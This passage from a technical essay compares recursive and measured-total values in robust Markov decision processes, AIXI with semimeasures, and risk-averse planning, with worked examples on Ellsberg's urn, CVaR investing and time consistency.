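One remedy is to replace the designer's set with the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Epstein and Schneider use Daniel Ellsberg's urn to show a drawback this can have. Of the urn's 90 balls, 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or green in an unknown proportion. Suppose the agent thinks the probability of blue is between 1/6 and 1/2. It draws a ball, learns whether the ball is green, and later learns the exact colour. It can bet on "red or green" or on "blue or green".

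| Lowest probability of winning | Red or green | Blue or green |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, original set | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| After learning that the ball is not green | 2/5 | 1/3 |
| At the start, smallest rectangular set | 1/2 | 4/9 |

At the start, the agent prefers "blue or green", which wins with probability 2/3 under every model. If it then learns that the ball is not green, it would rather have bet on "red or green", and if the ball is green, both bets win. The agent's first choice therefore conflicts with its later preferences.

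The rectangular set removes the conflict, but only by making the agent prefer "red or green" from the start. It does this by combining a high probability that the ball is not green with a high share of red among the non-green balls. In one of the added models, the probability of red is 5/9, although the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red.

If the agent learned first whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular, and the conflict would not arise. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) points out that the term "rectangular" can mislead because a set is rectangular only relative to the order in which information arrives.

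Epstein and Schneider accept that time consistency is problematic in the urn example. Elsewhere they defend the larger set by distinguishing the processes an agent thinks possible from the set that describes its preferences. The preference set also reflects the agent's reasoning by backward induction, so it can include processes the agent does not believe in. They know of no other case where this leads to odd choices, but admit they cannot prove there is none. Their defence makes sense of a consistent agent's behaviour, but it is less helpful to a designer who wants to know how badly a plan could really turn out, because no coin in the designer's set gives the two-toss bet an expected reward as low as 0.2.

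### Robust Markov decision processes

Control theorists call a sequential decision problem with a set of possible transition probabilities a robust Markov decision process. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) construct this set from past observations so that it contains the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. A plan's lowest expected total over the set is then a lower bound on its true expected total, with at least that confidence. Enlarging the set to make it rectangular keeps the bound valid but may lower it.

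In 2005, Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui showed that a step-by-step calculation works if the transition probabilities can vary independently for every pair of state and control. Wiesemann and colleagues later showed that independence between states is enough. Sets of possible probabilities with either kind of independence are called rectangular. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that no other sets allow such a calculation in every problem. Some other sets do allow it when the reward does not depend on the next state, but there is then always a rectangular set that gives the same values. This exception would not apply to the toy climate problem, where the reward depends on the next state.

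For a general set of models, even evaluating a given plan is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast general method. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves this with a construction we can picture as a traveller moving between towns. The traveller earns 1 at each visit to the home town and nothing elsewhere, and later rewards count less. Each model assigns a probability to each road, and the probabilities on the roads into any one town must add up to 1. This restriction links the probabilities in different towns, so the set is not rectangular.

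In the worst model, the traveller stays away from home for as long as possible. If there are *n* towns, the total reaches its lowest conceivable value only if the traveller comes home exactly every *n* steps, which requires a round trip that visits every town once. Calculating the plan's lowest expected total is therefore NP-hard, because the result would show whether such a round trip exists, and determining that is already known to be NP-hard.

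Choosing a plan is no easier. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that finding even a nearly optimal plan can be NP-hard when the transition probabilities form a rectangular set and the costs come from a finite list of complete cost functions.

The problem is difficult partly because the best control in one state can depend on what happens in another. In a simplified version of an example by Grand-Clément, the expected rewards in two states depend on an unknown number *p* between 0 and 1. The first state has an expected reward of 1 − *p*. In the second, the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble with an expected reward of 2*p* − 1. An agent that starts in the second state takes the sure 0, because the gamble's expected reward could be as low as −1.

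Now suppose that a fair coin toss decides where the agent starts. Its best plan is to take the gamble with probability ½ whenever it lands in the second state. The expected reward is then ¼ whatever *p* is, because the gamble is worth most when the first state is worth least. The recursive calculation doesn't account for this hedge because it takes the lowest value of each state separately, which is 0 in both.

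### Models that stay the same

Even if the probabilities vary independently between states, they may either stay the same or change from one visit to the next. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes Iyengar's distinction between these cases. In the static case, the probabilities are unknown but the same every time the agent uses a given control in a given state. In the dynamic case, they may change each time. The recursive value belongs to the dynamic case. Iyengar used the dynamic case even for a problem that fitted the static case better, because finding the best plan in the static case is NP-hard.

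Iyengar also proved that the two cases give the same value to a plan that repeats one policy, provided that the probabilities vary independently for every state and control. But a plan that learns can do better when the model is fixed. We can adapt another of Grand-Clément's examples to show this. An agent has two buttons and ten rounds. One button always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it presses a button at random in the first round and then always presses the one that gives 1, its expected total is 9.5, whichever button that is. A recursion that keeps no record of earlier rounds allows the buttons to swap in any round. The best plan under that recursion is to press at random in all ten rounds, for an expected total of 5.

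Adding the first result to the state solves this problem, because that result rules out one of the models. This remedy fails when the evidence is less conclusive, because Bayes' rule, applied to each model separately, discards a model only if that model gave the observation a probability of 0. Even if the unknown coin lands heads a hundred times in a row, both models remain in the set, and the recursion still allows for a probability of 0.2 on the next toss. Epstein and Schneider let the one-step sets depend on the history, so a designer can narrow them as evidence accumulates but must decide how.

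### Updating without abandoning the plan

Suppose the agent can exchange its bet for a sure 0.5 after the first of the two tosses. The best plan at the start is to keep the bet whatever happens, which gives a lowest expected total of 0.68. But if the first toss is heads and the agent updates each model separately, the bet is worth only 0.2, so the agent will exchange it.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel found an update rule that prevents this change of mind. It is part of infra-Bayesianism, their theory of learning for agents whose environment is too complex to model exactly. For each model, the agent keeps the probability that the model gave to the observed result and the expected reward that it assigned to the branches that did not occur. To evaluate an option, the agent multiplies the option's value under that model by this probability, then adds the expected reward from the other branches.

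| Model | Probability of the observed heads | Expected reward from the tails branch | Keep the bet | Take the sure 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads with probability 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.04 = 0.68 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.04 = 0.44 |
| Heads with probability 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.64 = 0.68 | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.64 = 0.74 |
| Lowest | | | 0.68 | 0.44 |

The agent keeps the bet. Each sum in the last two columns is the expected total of a complete plan, so the agent makes the same comparison it would have made before the first toss.

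The rule then shifts and rescales the results so that a sure 0 is worth 0 and a sure 1 is worth 1. Here this means subtracting 0.04 and dividing by 0.8, which makes the bet worth 0.8 and the sure reward 0.5. If the set contains only one model, the reward from the other branches cancels out in this step, and the update reduces to Bayes' rule. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described the same update in 1993, in terms of preferences.

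Kosoy and Appel also reduce the caution that Rigter criticises. Their agent can assign ordinary probabilities to several sets of models and assume the worst only within each set. If every plan has the same lowest expected total under one of these sets, that set does not affect the agent's choice, however bad the total is.

The drawback of the update rule is that rewards the agent can no longer receive affect its decisions. One of Epstein and Schneider's axioms rules this out by requiring preferences to depend only on what can still happen. Because they keep both that axiom and time consistency, they must restrict the agent to rectangular sets. Kosoy and Appel give up the axiom, so their agent can keep its original plan with sets of any shape.

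As a result, two agents with the same models and the same evidence can make different choices. Suppose the bet had paid only for two heads, so that the tails branch was worth nothing. After heads, the lowest value before rescaling would be 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for keeping the bet and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for the sure reward. This agent would exchange the bet for the sure reward, although the chance of winning the bet after heads is the same as before.

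## What if the process may stop before the plan is finished?

Brede and Botta's definitions assume that the process lasts as long as the plan. If it can stop early, the probabilities of the possible next states add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that there is no next state. The measured total reward and the recursive value can then differ even when the measure is expected value, which otherwise makes them equal. This problem came up in research on AIXI, an idealised learning agent whose value has two definitions that do not always agree.

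### AIXI and semimeasures

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical model of an agent that can learn to act in any computable environment. At each step, the agent selects an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The true environment is unknown, so AIXI considers every environment a computer program can generate. An environment's starting weight halves with each extra bit in its shortest description, so simpler environments start with more weight. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule as percepts arrive and chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward under the weighted mixture.

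Some of the programs eventually stop producing percepts, either because they halt or because they keep computing without output. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) explain in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI cannot exclude these environments from its mixture, because the halting problem means no algorithm can tell in general which programs will stop producing output.

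A semimeasure describes such environments. It assigns a probability to every finite string of percepts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) stresses that this is the probability that the output begins with the string. If the output never stops, the probability of a string equals the combined probability of all the strings that are one symbol longer. Under a semimeasure it can be greater, and the difference is the probability that the output stops there. (The "measure" in the name comes from measure theory and has nothing to do with condensing outcomes into one number.)

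*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a simple example. With probability ½ a process produces nothing, and otherwise it produces an endless series of fair coin flips, written as 0s and 1s. The first symbol is 0 or 1, each with probability ¼. The remaining ½ is the probability that there is no first symbol.

### The iterative and the recursive value

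Hutter defines AIXI's value for plans without a fixed end by extending a method from game-playing programs, which look a certain number of moves ahead and assess the positions they reach. He multiplies the total discounted reward of each *m*-step history by that history's probability, then adds up the results. The iterative value is the limit of this sum as *m* grows without bound.

The recursive value still weights each possible next percept by its probability, one step at a time. Over all the steps, this multiplies each reward by the probability of receiving it. The iterative value instead multiplies each reward by the probability of both receiving it and continuing to the horizon. If the environment never stops, the two probabilities are equal, and so are the two values.

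Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, give an example in which the process can stop and the recursive and iterative values rank two actions differently. The first action gives a reward of 1, and then the world ends. The second gives a small positive reward ε, and the world goes on forever without any further reward. Apart from a common discount factor, the recursive values of the two actions are 1 and ε. But no history that begins with the first action lasts two steps, so its iterative value is 0. An agent that maximises the iterative value therefore chooses the second action, however small ε is.

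The iterative value ignores histories that end, but it does not divide by the probability of survival. It is therefore not a conditional expectation, although Leike and Hutter describe it as conditioning on surviving forever. Suppose a reward of 1 is followed by a 50% chance that the world ends, and there are no other rewards. The expected reward given survival and the recursive value are both 1, but the iterative value is ½.

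Leike and Hutter write V for the iterative value and W for the recursive one. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), swaps the two letters, but its proof for the example of the ending world still uses V for the iterative value.

### The same gap in a two-step plan

For a fixed number of steps, the iterative value is a measured total reward. This follows from the definitions, though neither Brede and Botta nor the papers on AIXI make the connection.

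The measure can multiply each outcome by its probability and add the results even if the probabilities sum to some number *s* below 1. The certainty and nesting conditions still hold, for the same reasons as for the ordinary expected value. The addition condition fails, because adding *v* to every outcome raises the measure by *s* × *v* instead of *v*. For example, if the only outcome is a reward of 1 with probability ½, the measure is ½. Adding 1 to that reward raises the measure to 1, but the addition condition requires 1½.

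Now limit the ending-world example to two steps and ignore discounting.

| First action | Complete two-step trajectories | Measured total reward | Recursive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 1, and the world ends | none | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Take ε, and the world goes on | one, with a total of ε | ε | ε + 0 = ε |

Brede and Botta's requirement that every control lead to at least one next state excludes the first row, but that requirement alone would not exclude a process that only might stop. Suppose the first step gives a reward of 1, and the second step takes place with probability ½ and also gives a reward of 1. The only complete trajectory has a total reward of 2 and a probability of ½, so the measured total reward is 1. The recursive value is 1 + ½ × 1 = 1½, which is the expected reward received, since the agent receives 1 or 2 with equal probability. The difference of ½ is the first reward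 multiplied by the probability of stopping after it. In general, the recursive value exceeds the measured total reward by the expected reward from trajectories that stop early.

This reverses the usual relation between the two values, because the recursion gives the expected reward and the measured total omits some of it. We can fix the measured total by adding a "stopped" state that pays 0 forever and giving it the missing probability. The probabilities then add to 1, and both calculations give the original recursive value. Martin and colleagues prove that adding such a state never changes the recursive value of any policy, but it does change the iterative value of the first action in the ending world from 0 to 1.

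Because the addition condition fails, the iterative value is also inconsistent over time. In a constructed example, the first step gives a reward of 1 whatever the agent does. At the second step, a safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky one gives 0.4 with probability ½ and otherwise ends the world. If the world still exists after that, it continues without rewards.

| Action at the second step | Iterative value at the start | Iterative value after the first step | Recursive value at the start | Recursive value after the first step |
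|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Risky | ½ × 1.4 = 0.7 | ½ × 0.4 = 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

At the start, the iterative agent plans to avoid the risk, because the end of the world would cancel the reward of 1 it is about to receive. Once it has that reward, only future rewards count, so it takes the risk. Leike and Hutter call a policy optimal if it has the highest possible value after every history. They state that every environment has an optimal policy, but this one has none under the iterative value.

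### Which version can a computer approximate?

Leike and Hutter prefer the recursive value for a different reason. They compare how hard each version of AIXI is to compute, and leave open whether an agent should expect its environment to end.

No version of AIXI is computable. If one were, a program could simulate it and give reward 0 for as long as the agent acts as predicted, then reward 1 at every step after the agent first deviates. AIXI assigns this program some positive weight and would learn to expect 0 from its own behaviour. Deviating would then look better than continuing, so the agent would not be optimal, which contradicts its definition.

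The next best property is limit computability. A function is limit computable if some program produces a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, even if nobody can tell when the guesses have become accurate. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent without this property would be useless as a guide to practical research. Harder problems form a hierarchy above limit computability, and each level requires an imaginary device that answers halting questions about the level below.

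| Version of AIXI | Choosing exactly the best action | Staying within a fixed margin of the best value |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive, discounted, no fixed end | at most one level above limit computable | limit computable |
| Iterative, discounted, no fixed end | at most two levels above | at most one level above, and sometimes not limit computable |
| Either one, with a fixed lifetime | at most one level above | limit computable |

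Exact choices are harder because the agent must determine whether two actions have exactly the same value. Allowing a small margin avoids this, and the margin can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate.

The remaining difference between the recursive and the iterative version comes from environments that may end. Suppose one action gives a reward of ½ at every step forever. Another gives 1 at every step, but before each reward the environment waits for a different program to halt. If one of them never halts, the environment produces nothing more. The iterative value of the second action is high if all the programs halt and 0 if even one does not, so the agent has to determine whether infinitely many programs all halt. The recursive value counts the rewards given before the environment stops. With discounting, rewards far in the future hardly matter, so knowing whether a finite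 number of the programs halt is enough to get within the margin.

Leike and Hutter build such an environment into the mixture by choosing a suitable programming language for measuring description length. Their proof therefore shows only for some languages that near-optimal iterative AIXI is not limit computable. The result for recursive AIXI holds for every language. With a fixed lifetime the computational advantage disappears, although an iterative agent with a lifetime of two steps or more would still take the ε. If the agent knows its environment and the environment never stops, the two values are equal and an ordinary computer can find a near-optimal policy.

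### The hidden reward for stopping

Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, after which it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. Since stopping is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever, the recursive value in effect assigns death a reward of 0, although nobody has specified one.

If the process can stop, adding the same amount to every reward can change the agent's choices, because plans that last longer gain more. If it never stops, every plan gains equally. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain, immediate death when rewards are never negative, provided that it can still obtain some reward. When all rewards are negative, it seeks death if it can. Shifting the reward range from 0 to 1 down to −1 to 0 can therefore turn the best action into the worst.

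They suggest that designers might use this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it could, instead of improving itself without limit. They add that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that it would be quite difficult to design a relatively safe way for it to end itself.

A learning agent also misjudges the risk, because it can never observe its own death. Suppose it gives equal weight to two otherwise identical environments, one that never stops and one that stops with probability 0.1 at each step. If the agent survives ten steps, the second environment's weight falls from 50% to about 26%, even if that environment is the true one. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the chance of dying at the next step tends to zero along the path it follows, whatever the true chance is. It may still believe that other actions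 are deadly, since an agent that has always stayed away from a cliff has no evidence that it would survive the fall.

### Death or ignorance?

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program that stops producing percepts may be a hypothesis that makes no further predictions. On this reading, the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next. The semimeasure then stands for a set of models, namely all the probability distributions that divide the missing probability among the possible continuations, and the agent should consider every one of them.

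For bounded rewards, a plan's lowest expected total reward over this set equals the Choquet integral, a generalised expected value that Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. If the total is a nonnegative whole number, the integral is the probability that the total is at least 1, plus the probability that it is at least 2, and so on. In the earlier example, the first step gave a reward of 1, and the second happened with probability ½ and gave another 1. The total is at least 1 with probability 1, since every continuation includes the first reward, and at least 2 with probability ½. The Choquet integral is therefore 1 + ½ = 1½, the same as the recursive value.

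Wyeth and Hutter prove that the measured total reward and the recursive value are always equal if there are finitely many possible rewards, none of them is negative and one of them is 0. The worst continuation of any history then gives a reward of 0 at every step, and the recursive value also counts every reward as 0 after the environment stops.

Wyeth and Hutter's example of a "perilous" environment shows why 0 must be a possible reward. At each step, a safe action pays 1, while a risky action pays 2 with probability ½ and otherwise ends the process without paying. A reward at step *t* has a weight of 1/2^*t*, so the weights add up to 1. The recursive value is 1 for always choosing the safe action and ⅔ for always choosing the risky one. Wyeth and Hutter note that if 0 is not a possible reward, the Choquet integral of the risky plan is higher than ⅔, because the lowest reward is then 1 and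 the worst continuation pays it forever. The integral is 4/3, which makes the risky plan preferable to the safe one. The iterative value of the risky plan is 0, since the process is certain to end eventually.

If we subtract the same amount from both rewards, the two values behave differently.

| Rewards (safe, risky) | Recursive value, safe | Recursive value, risky | Choquet integral, safe | Choquet integral, risky |
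|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | ⅔ | 1 | 4/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| −1, 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −⅔ |

The Choquet integral falls by 1 in each row for both plans, because the probabilities in every distribution in the set add up to 1. It always favours the risky plan by ⅓, whereas the recursive value favours the safe plan in the first row and the risky plan in the other two. An agent that interprets the missing probability as ignorance therefore doesn't need a carefully chosen zero point, but it may accept a high risk of stopping because it assumes that rewards will continue.

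Wyeth and Hutter developed this approach to replace AIXI's total reward with any utility function that assigns a number to each history. If stopping means death, the designer must also assign utilities to histories that end. If it means ignorance, utilities for endless histories are enough. In both cases they require the utility to be continuous, so that events in the distant future make little difference. Otherwise there may be no best plan. Suppose an agent can claim a single undiscounted reward, worth 1 − 1/*t* at step *t*. It should claim the reward at some point, but waiting one more step is always better.

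The interpretation also affects computability. If a program can approximate both the utility and the semimeasure from below, with estimates that never decrease, it can approximate the Choquet integral in the same way. This property is stronger than limit computability, and the standard value under the death interpretation can lack it when rewards may be negative. The stronger property does not directly improve the result for near-optimal AIXI, which only needs limit-computable values.

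Wyeth and Hutter suggest looking for a principled way to rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. They do not claim that ignorance justifies assuming the worst. The most common proposal, from Ray Solomonoff, divides the probability of each possible next percept by the sum of those probabilities. In the perilous environment with rewards of 1 and 2, this would treat the risky action as certain to yield its reward and give the risky plan a value of 2.

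## Which of the two values should an agent be built to maximise?

When different plans maximise the two values, the mathematics doesn't determine which plan the agent should follow. The designer has to decide whether the agent should maximise the measure of its total reward, taken once from the start, or the recursive value, which applies the measure again at every step. This choice also affects whether the agent will keep to its own plans.

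### The case for the measured total reward

Brede and Botta treat the measured total reward as the specification, a statement of what a solution has to achieve, and the recursive value as a program that has to meet it. They describe their proof as turning a slow but "obviously correct" calculation into a fast one. By this standard, when the measure is the sum, the recursive value of 13 for the climate plan is wrong because the measured total reward is 21. They adopt the standard by analogy with textbooks on stochastic problems, and don't argue that decision makers with other measures ought to care about totals.

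One reason to care about the total reward is that people live with the overall result. Rigter suggests letting patients choose between an aggressive treatment and a safer one according to their own attitude to risk. To choose between them, patients need to know how often each treatment fails and how bad the worst results are. The nested CVaR of a treatment takes the worst 5% again at every appointment, and few patients could say what value they would accept.

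Testing is also a reason to maximise a value based on total reward. A tester runs the system many times, adds up the reward within each run and summarises the totals. The result doesn't depend on how the system divides its work into steps, whereas the nested CVaR of ten coin tosses rose from 0 to about 7.54 when the agent tossed them all at once.

Such a score can still be fragile. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* proves that an arbitrarily small share of extreme outcomes can change CVaR by any amount. In a test of 1,000 runs, a recording error that lowers the total reward of one of the worst 50 runs by 1,000 lowers the mean of those 50 by 20. Nested CVaR has the same weakness at each step.

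### The case for the recursive value

A plan with a high value at the start is worth little if the agent will not carry it out. Rudloff, Street and Valladão (2014), in *Time Consistency and Risk Averse Dynamic Decision Models*, call a policy time-consistent if and only if the agent will implement its planned decisions. Backward induction with the recursive value produces a time-consistent plan because it chooses each later part of the plan by the standard the agent will apply when it gets there.

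Other plans with the same recursive value may include a poor choice that the agent will later want to change. Shapiro and Ugurlu (2018) explain in *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* that this cannot happen if the best plan is unique, or if every one-step measure strictly improves whenever some possible outcome improves and none gets worse.

Maximising the recursive value also allows simpler agents, whose policies need only the current state. For many objectives on the total reward, no such policy is optimal, and Ávila Pires and colleagues point out that learning policies that use the whole history can be intractable.

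Rudloff and colleagues think that people rarely use recursive objectives partly because these objectives lack an economic interpretation, so the researchers supply one. The recursive value is a certainty equivalent built up in stages. At each step, the agent replaces the uncertain future with the sure amount it would accept instead. This makes good sense for an investor who could sell at every date, but less for a patient, who can't sell a half-finished treatment.

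Shapiro gives a more general argument. An agent's decisions can depend only on what it has learned so far. The agent also knows which scenarios have become impossible, and Shapiro considers it reasonable to require that its optimal decisions not depend on them. Static CVaR violates this requirement in the earlier example with the empty state.

An agent can keep to its plan and still violate the principle. Shapiro considers an objective that sums a separate CVaR for each step's cost. One can solve it backwards after fixing a target for each step at the start. But the best targets depend on every scenario, so the later decisions do too, and Shapiro classifies the formulation as inconsistent. The same is true of static CVaR with a fixed target, even though an agent that keeps its target never changes its plan.

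Shapiro treats the principle as a further consideration and does not claim that violating it makes a policy unusable. In *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs* (2016), Shapiro and Pichler call the underlying idea of never changing a plan rather vague, because it doesn't specify which criterion the agent should apply at later stages. Some goals also give a reason to reject the principle, such as limiting the risk of a whole plan. That limit covers all the plan's scenarios together, so the agent cannot tell how much risk it may take in one branch without knowing how much it would have taken in the others.

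### An investor who changes plans

Rudloff and colleagues show how much a change of plan can cost an investor who starts with 1 and makes two investment decisions. A safe asset keeps its value, while a risky one either doubles or halves at each step with equal probability. The investor maximises the average of two numbers, the expected final wealth and the mean of the worst 5% of final wealth. The four possible outcomes are equally likely, so the second number is the lowest final wealth.

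The best plan at the start is to put half the money into the risky asset. If the asset halves in value, the investor has 0.75 and keeps it all safe. If it doubles, the investor has 1.5 and puts everything into the risky asset. This gamble does not lower the worst case, because a loss leaves 0.75, the same as in the other branch.

Once the asset has doubled, however, the other branch is no longer possible. The investor now compares a sure 1.5 with a gamble that pays 3 or 0.75. The gamble has an expected value of 1.875 and a lowest value of 0.75, which average about 1.31, so the investor keeps the 1.5 safe.

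We can add an investor who foresees this change of mind and plans around it.

| Investor | Share in the risky asset at first | Share after it doubles | Final wealth in the four cases | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out the first plan | half | all | 3, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 1.031 |
| Changes the plan | half | none | 1.5, 1.5, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.938 |
| Foresees the change | none | none | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
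| Maximises the recursive value | none | none | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

The investor who changes the plan does worse than one who never takes a risk. The first investment was worthwhile only because of the second gamble, which this investor then refuses. Maximising the recursive value avoids the loss but also rules out the best plan. That plan's recursive value is only 0.891, because the recursion counts the risk of the second gamble separately.

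Here the change of plan makes the investor more cautious, whereas it made the agent less cautious in the example with the empty state.

### Should the agent keep its first plan?

The dispute is older than CVaR and can arise without uncertainty. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied people who give rewards less weight the further away they are. Suppose someone gives a reward a weight of 1 today, 0.5 tomorrow and 0.4 the day after. A reward of 2 tomorrow is worth 1 and a reward of 3 in two days is worth 1.2, so the person prefers the larger reward. But a day later the smaller reward is worth 2 and the larger one 1.5, so the person takes the smaller one. Strotz shows that only discounting at a constant rate rules out such reversals.

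Strotz thinks it is not rational to follow a plan merely because it used to be the best one. Someone who foresees a conflict can instead commit to a plan, as Odysseus did when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast. They can also use consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan that they will actually follow. In the investment example, consistent planning gives a value of 1 and commitment gives 1.031, so the investor should be willing to pay up to 0.031 of final wealth for a binding commitment.

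Committing software to a policy can be easy, because a designer can compute the policy in advance and leave out any routine for replanning. This is harder if the agent has to replan because its model of the world is incomplete.

In 1988 Peter Hammond argued that rational agents would not face this conflict. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) reconstructs his argument from two requirements. The first is that agents act on their preferences over the prospects they still face. The second is that they choose step by step as they would if they settled the whole course of action in advance. Together with some technical assumptions, these requirements imply that the agent maximises expected utility. Hill's *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* (2020) uses the term consequentialism for the idea that a decision maker ignores the history in the decision tree.

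The Allais paradox shows how the requirements can conflict. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Suppose the result depends on which of 100 tickets is drawn, and people choose only after learning that it isn't one of the first 89. In both problems, the remaining choice is between a sure $1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Someone who ignores the history must choose the same way both times, and so must act against one of the original preferences.

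The investor faces the same conflict after the asset doubles. Under Hammond's first requirement the investor should keep the 1.5 safe, but under the second they should gamble it. An investor who maximises the recursive value meets the first requirement, but meets the second only if the uncertainty still comes in two stages when the plan is settled in advance. If a single draw decided the final wealth, the investor would measure only once and prefer the first plan, valued at 1.031, to a sure 1.

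Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects the idea that past risks become irrelevant. As *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* summarises the position, the agent derives its later preferences from its original ones, taking into account the risks it has already borne. Such an investor still counts the fact that it could have ended up with 0.75 in the other branch. The second gamble therefore doesn't lower the worst case, and the investor takes it.

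Edward McClennen's resolute agent (1990) also takes the gamble, but does so because it has adopted the plan. Machina's and McClennen's agents both achieve the value of 1.031 without paying for a commitment. But they violate Shapiro's principle and may need to remember more than the current state. Two such investors with the same wealth and opportunities may act differently because of risks that are already over.

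Gustafsson (2022) defends each axiom of expected utility with money pumps, sequences of trades in which an agent pays to end up where it started. For instance, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can trade A for C, then C for B, then pay to get A back. Neither the measured total reward nor the recursive value can produce cyclic preferences at a single moment, because each ranks plans by a number. But an investor who pays 0.03 for a commitment ends up with the same investments as a resolute investor, minus the fee.

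*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* argues that Hammond's argument for expected utility fails because it does not settle what the agent ultimately values. If the agent values uncertain prospects in their own right, it may change its mind when the prospects change, and nobody has shown that to be irrational. If the agent values only outcomes, changing the plan or paying for a commitment can be a mistake, but the agent can avoid it by staying resolute. Rationality does not require expected utility in either case.

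If an agent works for someone else, which value it should maximise depends on that person's goal. If the goal is a measure of the total reward, the agent's later preferences don't count in themselves, and it should keep to its original plan. A client who may withdraw the money after the first step also has reason to care about the value at that point, so a recursive objective may describe that client's goal better.

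### What learning algorithms maximise

A designer's choice of learning algorithm settles which value the agent is built to maximise, even if the designer never considers the question. Temporal-difference learning keeps an estimate of the value of each state. After each step, it adds the reward just received to the estimate for the next state, and moves the estimate for the previous state part of the way towards this sum. Because it corrects one estimate with another, its target is a recursive value. Other algorithms wait until the end of an episode (one complete run) and learn from the measured total reward.

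With ordinary updates, both kinds of algorithm average what they observe, so both aim at the expected total reward. The targets can differ if the designer makes the updates cautious. Suppose an algorithm moves its estimate three times as far when a result is worse than expected as when it is better by the same amount. For a fair coin that pays 0 or 2, the estimate settles at 0.5, where the upward and downward moves are equal, although the expected reward is 1.

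If the agent tosses two such coins in a row, temporal-difference learning values the second coin at 0.5, so the first leads to 0.5 or 2.5, and the estimate for the pair settles at 1. If the algorithm instead applies the same cautious rule to the complete totals of 0, 2 or 4, the estimate settles at about 1.33. An agent offered a sure 1.2 instead of the coins will therefore accept it if trained by temporal-difference learning, but refuse it if trained on complete totals. A designer who trains the agent step by step and then evaluates it by the cautious statistic of its totals is testing it on a different objective from the one it was trained on.

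Some of the algorithms described earlier carry this risk. The ones that Naskar and colleagues tested in 2026 learn Porteus's recursive value, and the policy that maximises it can differ from the one that maximises the measured total reward. Chow and colleagues designed their algorithm to maximise static CVaR, but because of its recursion, the algorithm can choose a plan that doesn't.

Learning from whole episodes brings the training objective closer to the test, but it can waste data. To improve the worst 5% of totals, an algorithm might run 1,000 episodes and learn mainly from 50 of them. The algorithm can also miss the best plan if its policies depend only on the current state. An agent that instead selects the action with the best CVaR from that point on behaves like the investor who changes plans, and it may maximise neither value.

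### Keeping the expectation

A common compromise is to maximise an expected value and put the attitude to risk into the utility or reward. For example, an investor could maximise the expected logarithm of final wealth. Halving the investor's wealth then lowers utility by as much as doubling it would raise it, at any level of wealth. The designer can set the reward at each step to the logarithm of that step's growth factor, because these rewards sum to the logarithm of final wealth minus that of initial wealth, which is fixed. The measured total reward and the recursive value then agree, and ordinary learning algorithms apply.

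In Rudloff and colleagues' problem, an investor who maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth puts half the money into the risky asset at both steps, whatever happens at the first, and never wants to change the plan. The final wealth is 2.25, 1.125, 1.125 or 0.5625. But under the original objective, which balances the average against the worst 5% of outcomes, this plan is worth only 0.914, less than keeping everything in the safe asset. Someone who wants that balance should not use the logarithm.

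A utility function made for this problem does better. It equals half of the final wealth, minus 10 times any shortfall below 0.75. The factor of 10 is the weight on CVaR, ½, divided by the CVaR level, 0.05. An agent that maximises the expected value of this utility follows the original plan, including the second gamble, and only needs to know its current wealth and how many steps remain.

But the designer has to solve the whole problem to find the target of 0.75, and different assets or a longer plan would generally require a different target. Rudloff and colleagues also report the objection that an agent which keeps using the equations from the first step has an objective that makes no economic sense later.

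No single utility function can reproduce this objective in every problem, because CVaR violates the independence axiom. If a regulator limits the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, an engineer cannot translate that limit into one utility function for every portfolio, because the penalty that enforces it in one portfolio may be too weak or too strong in another.
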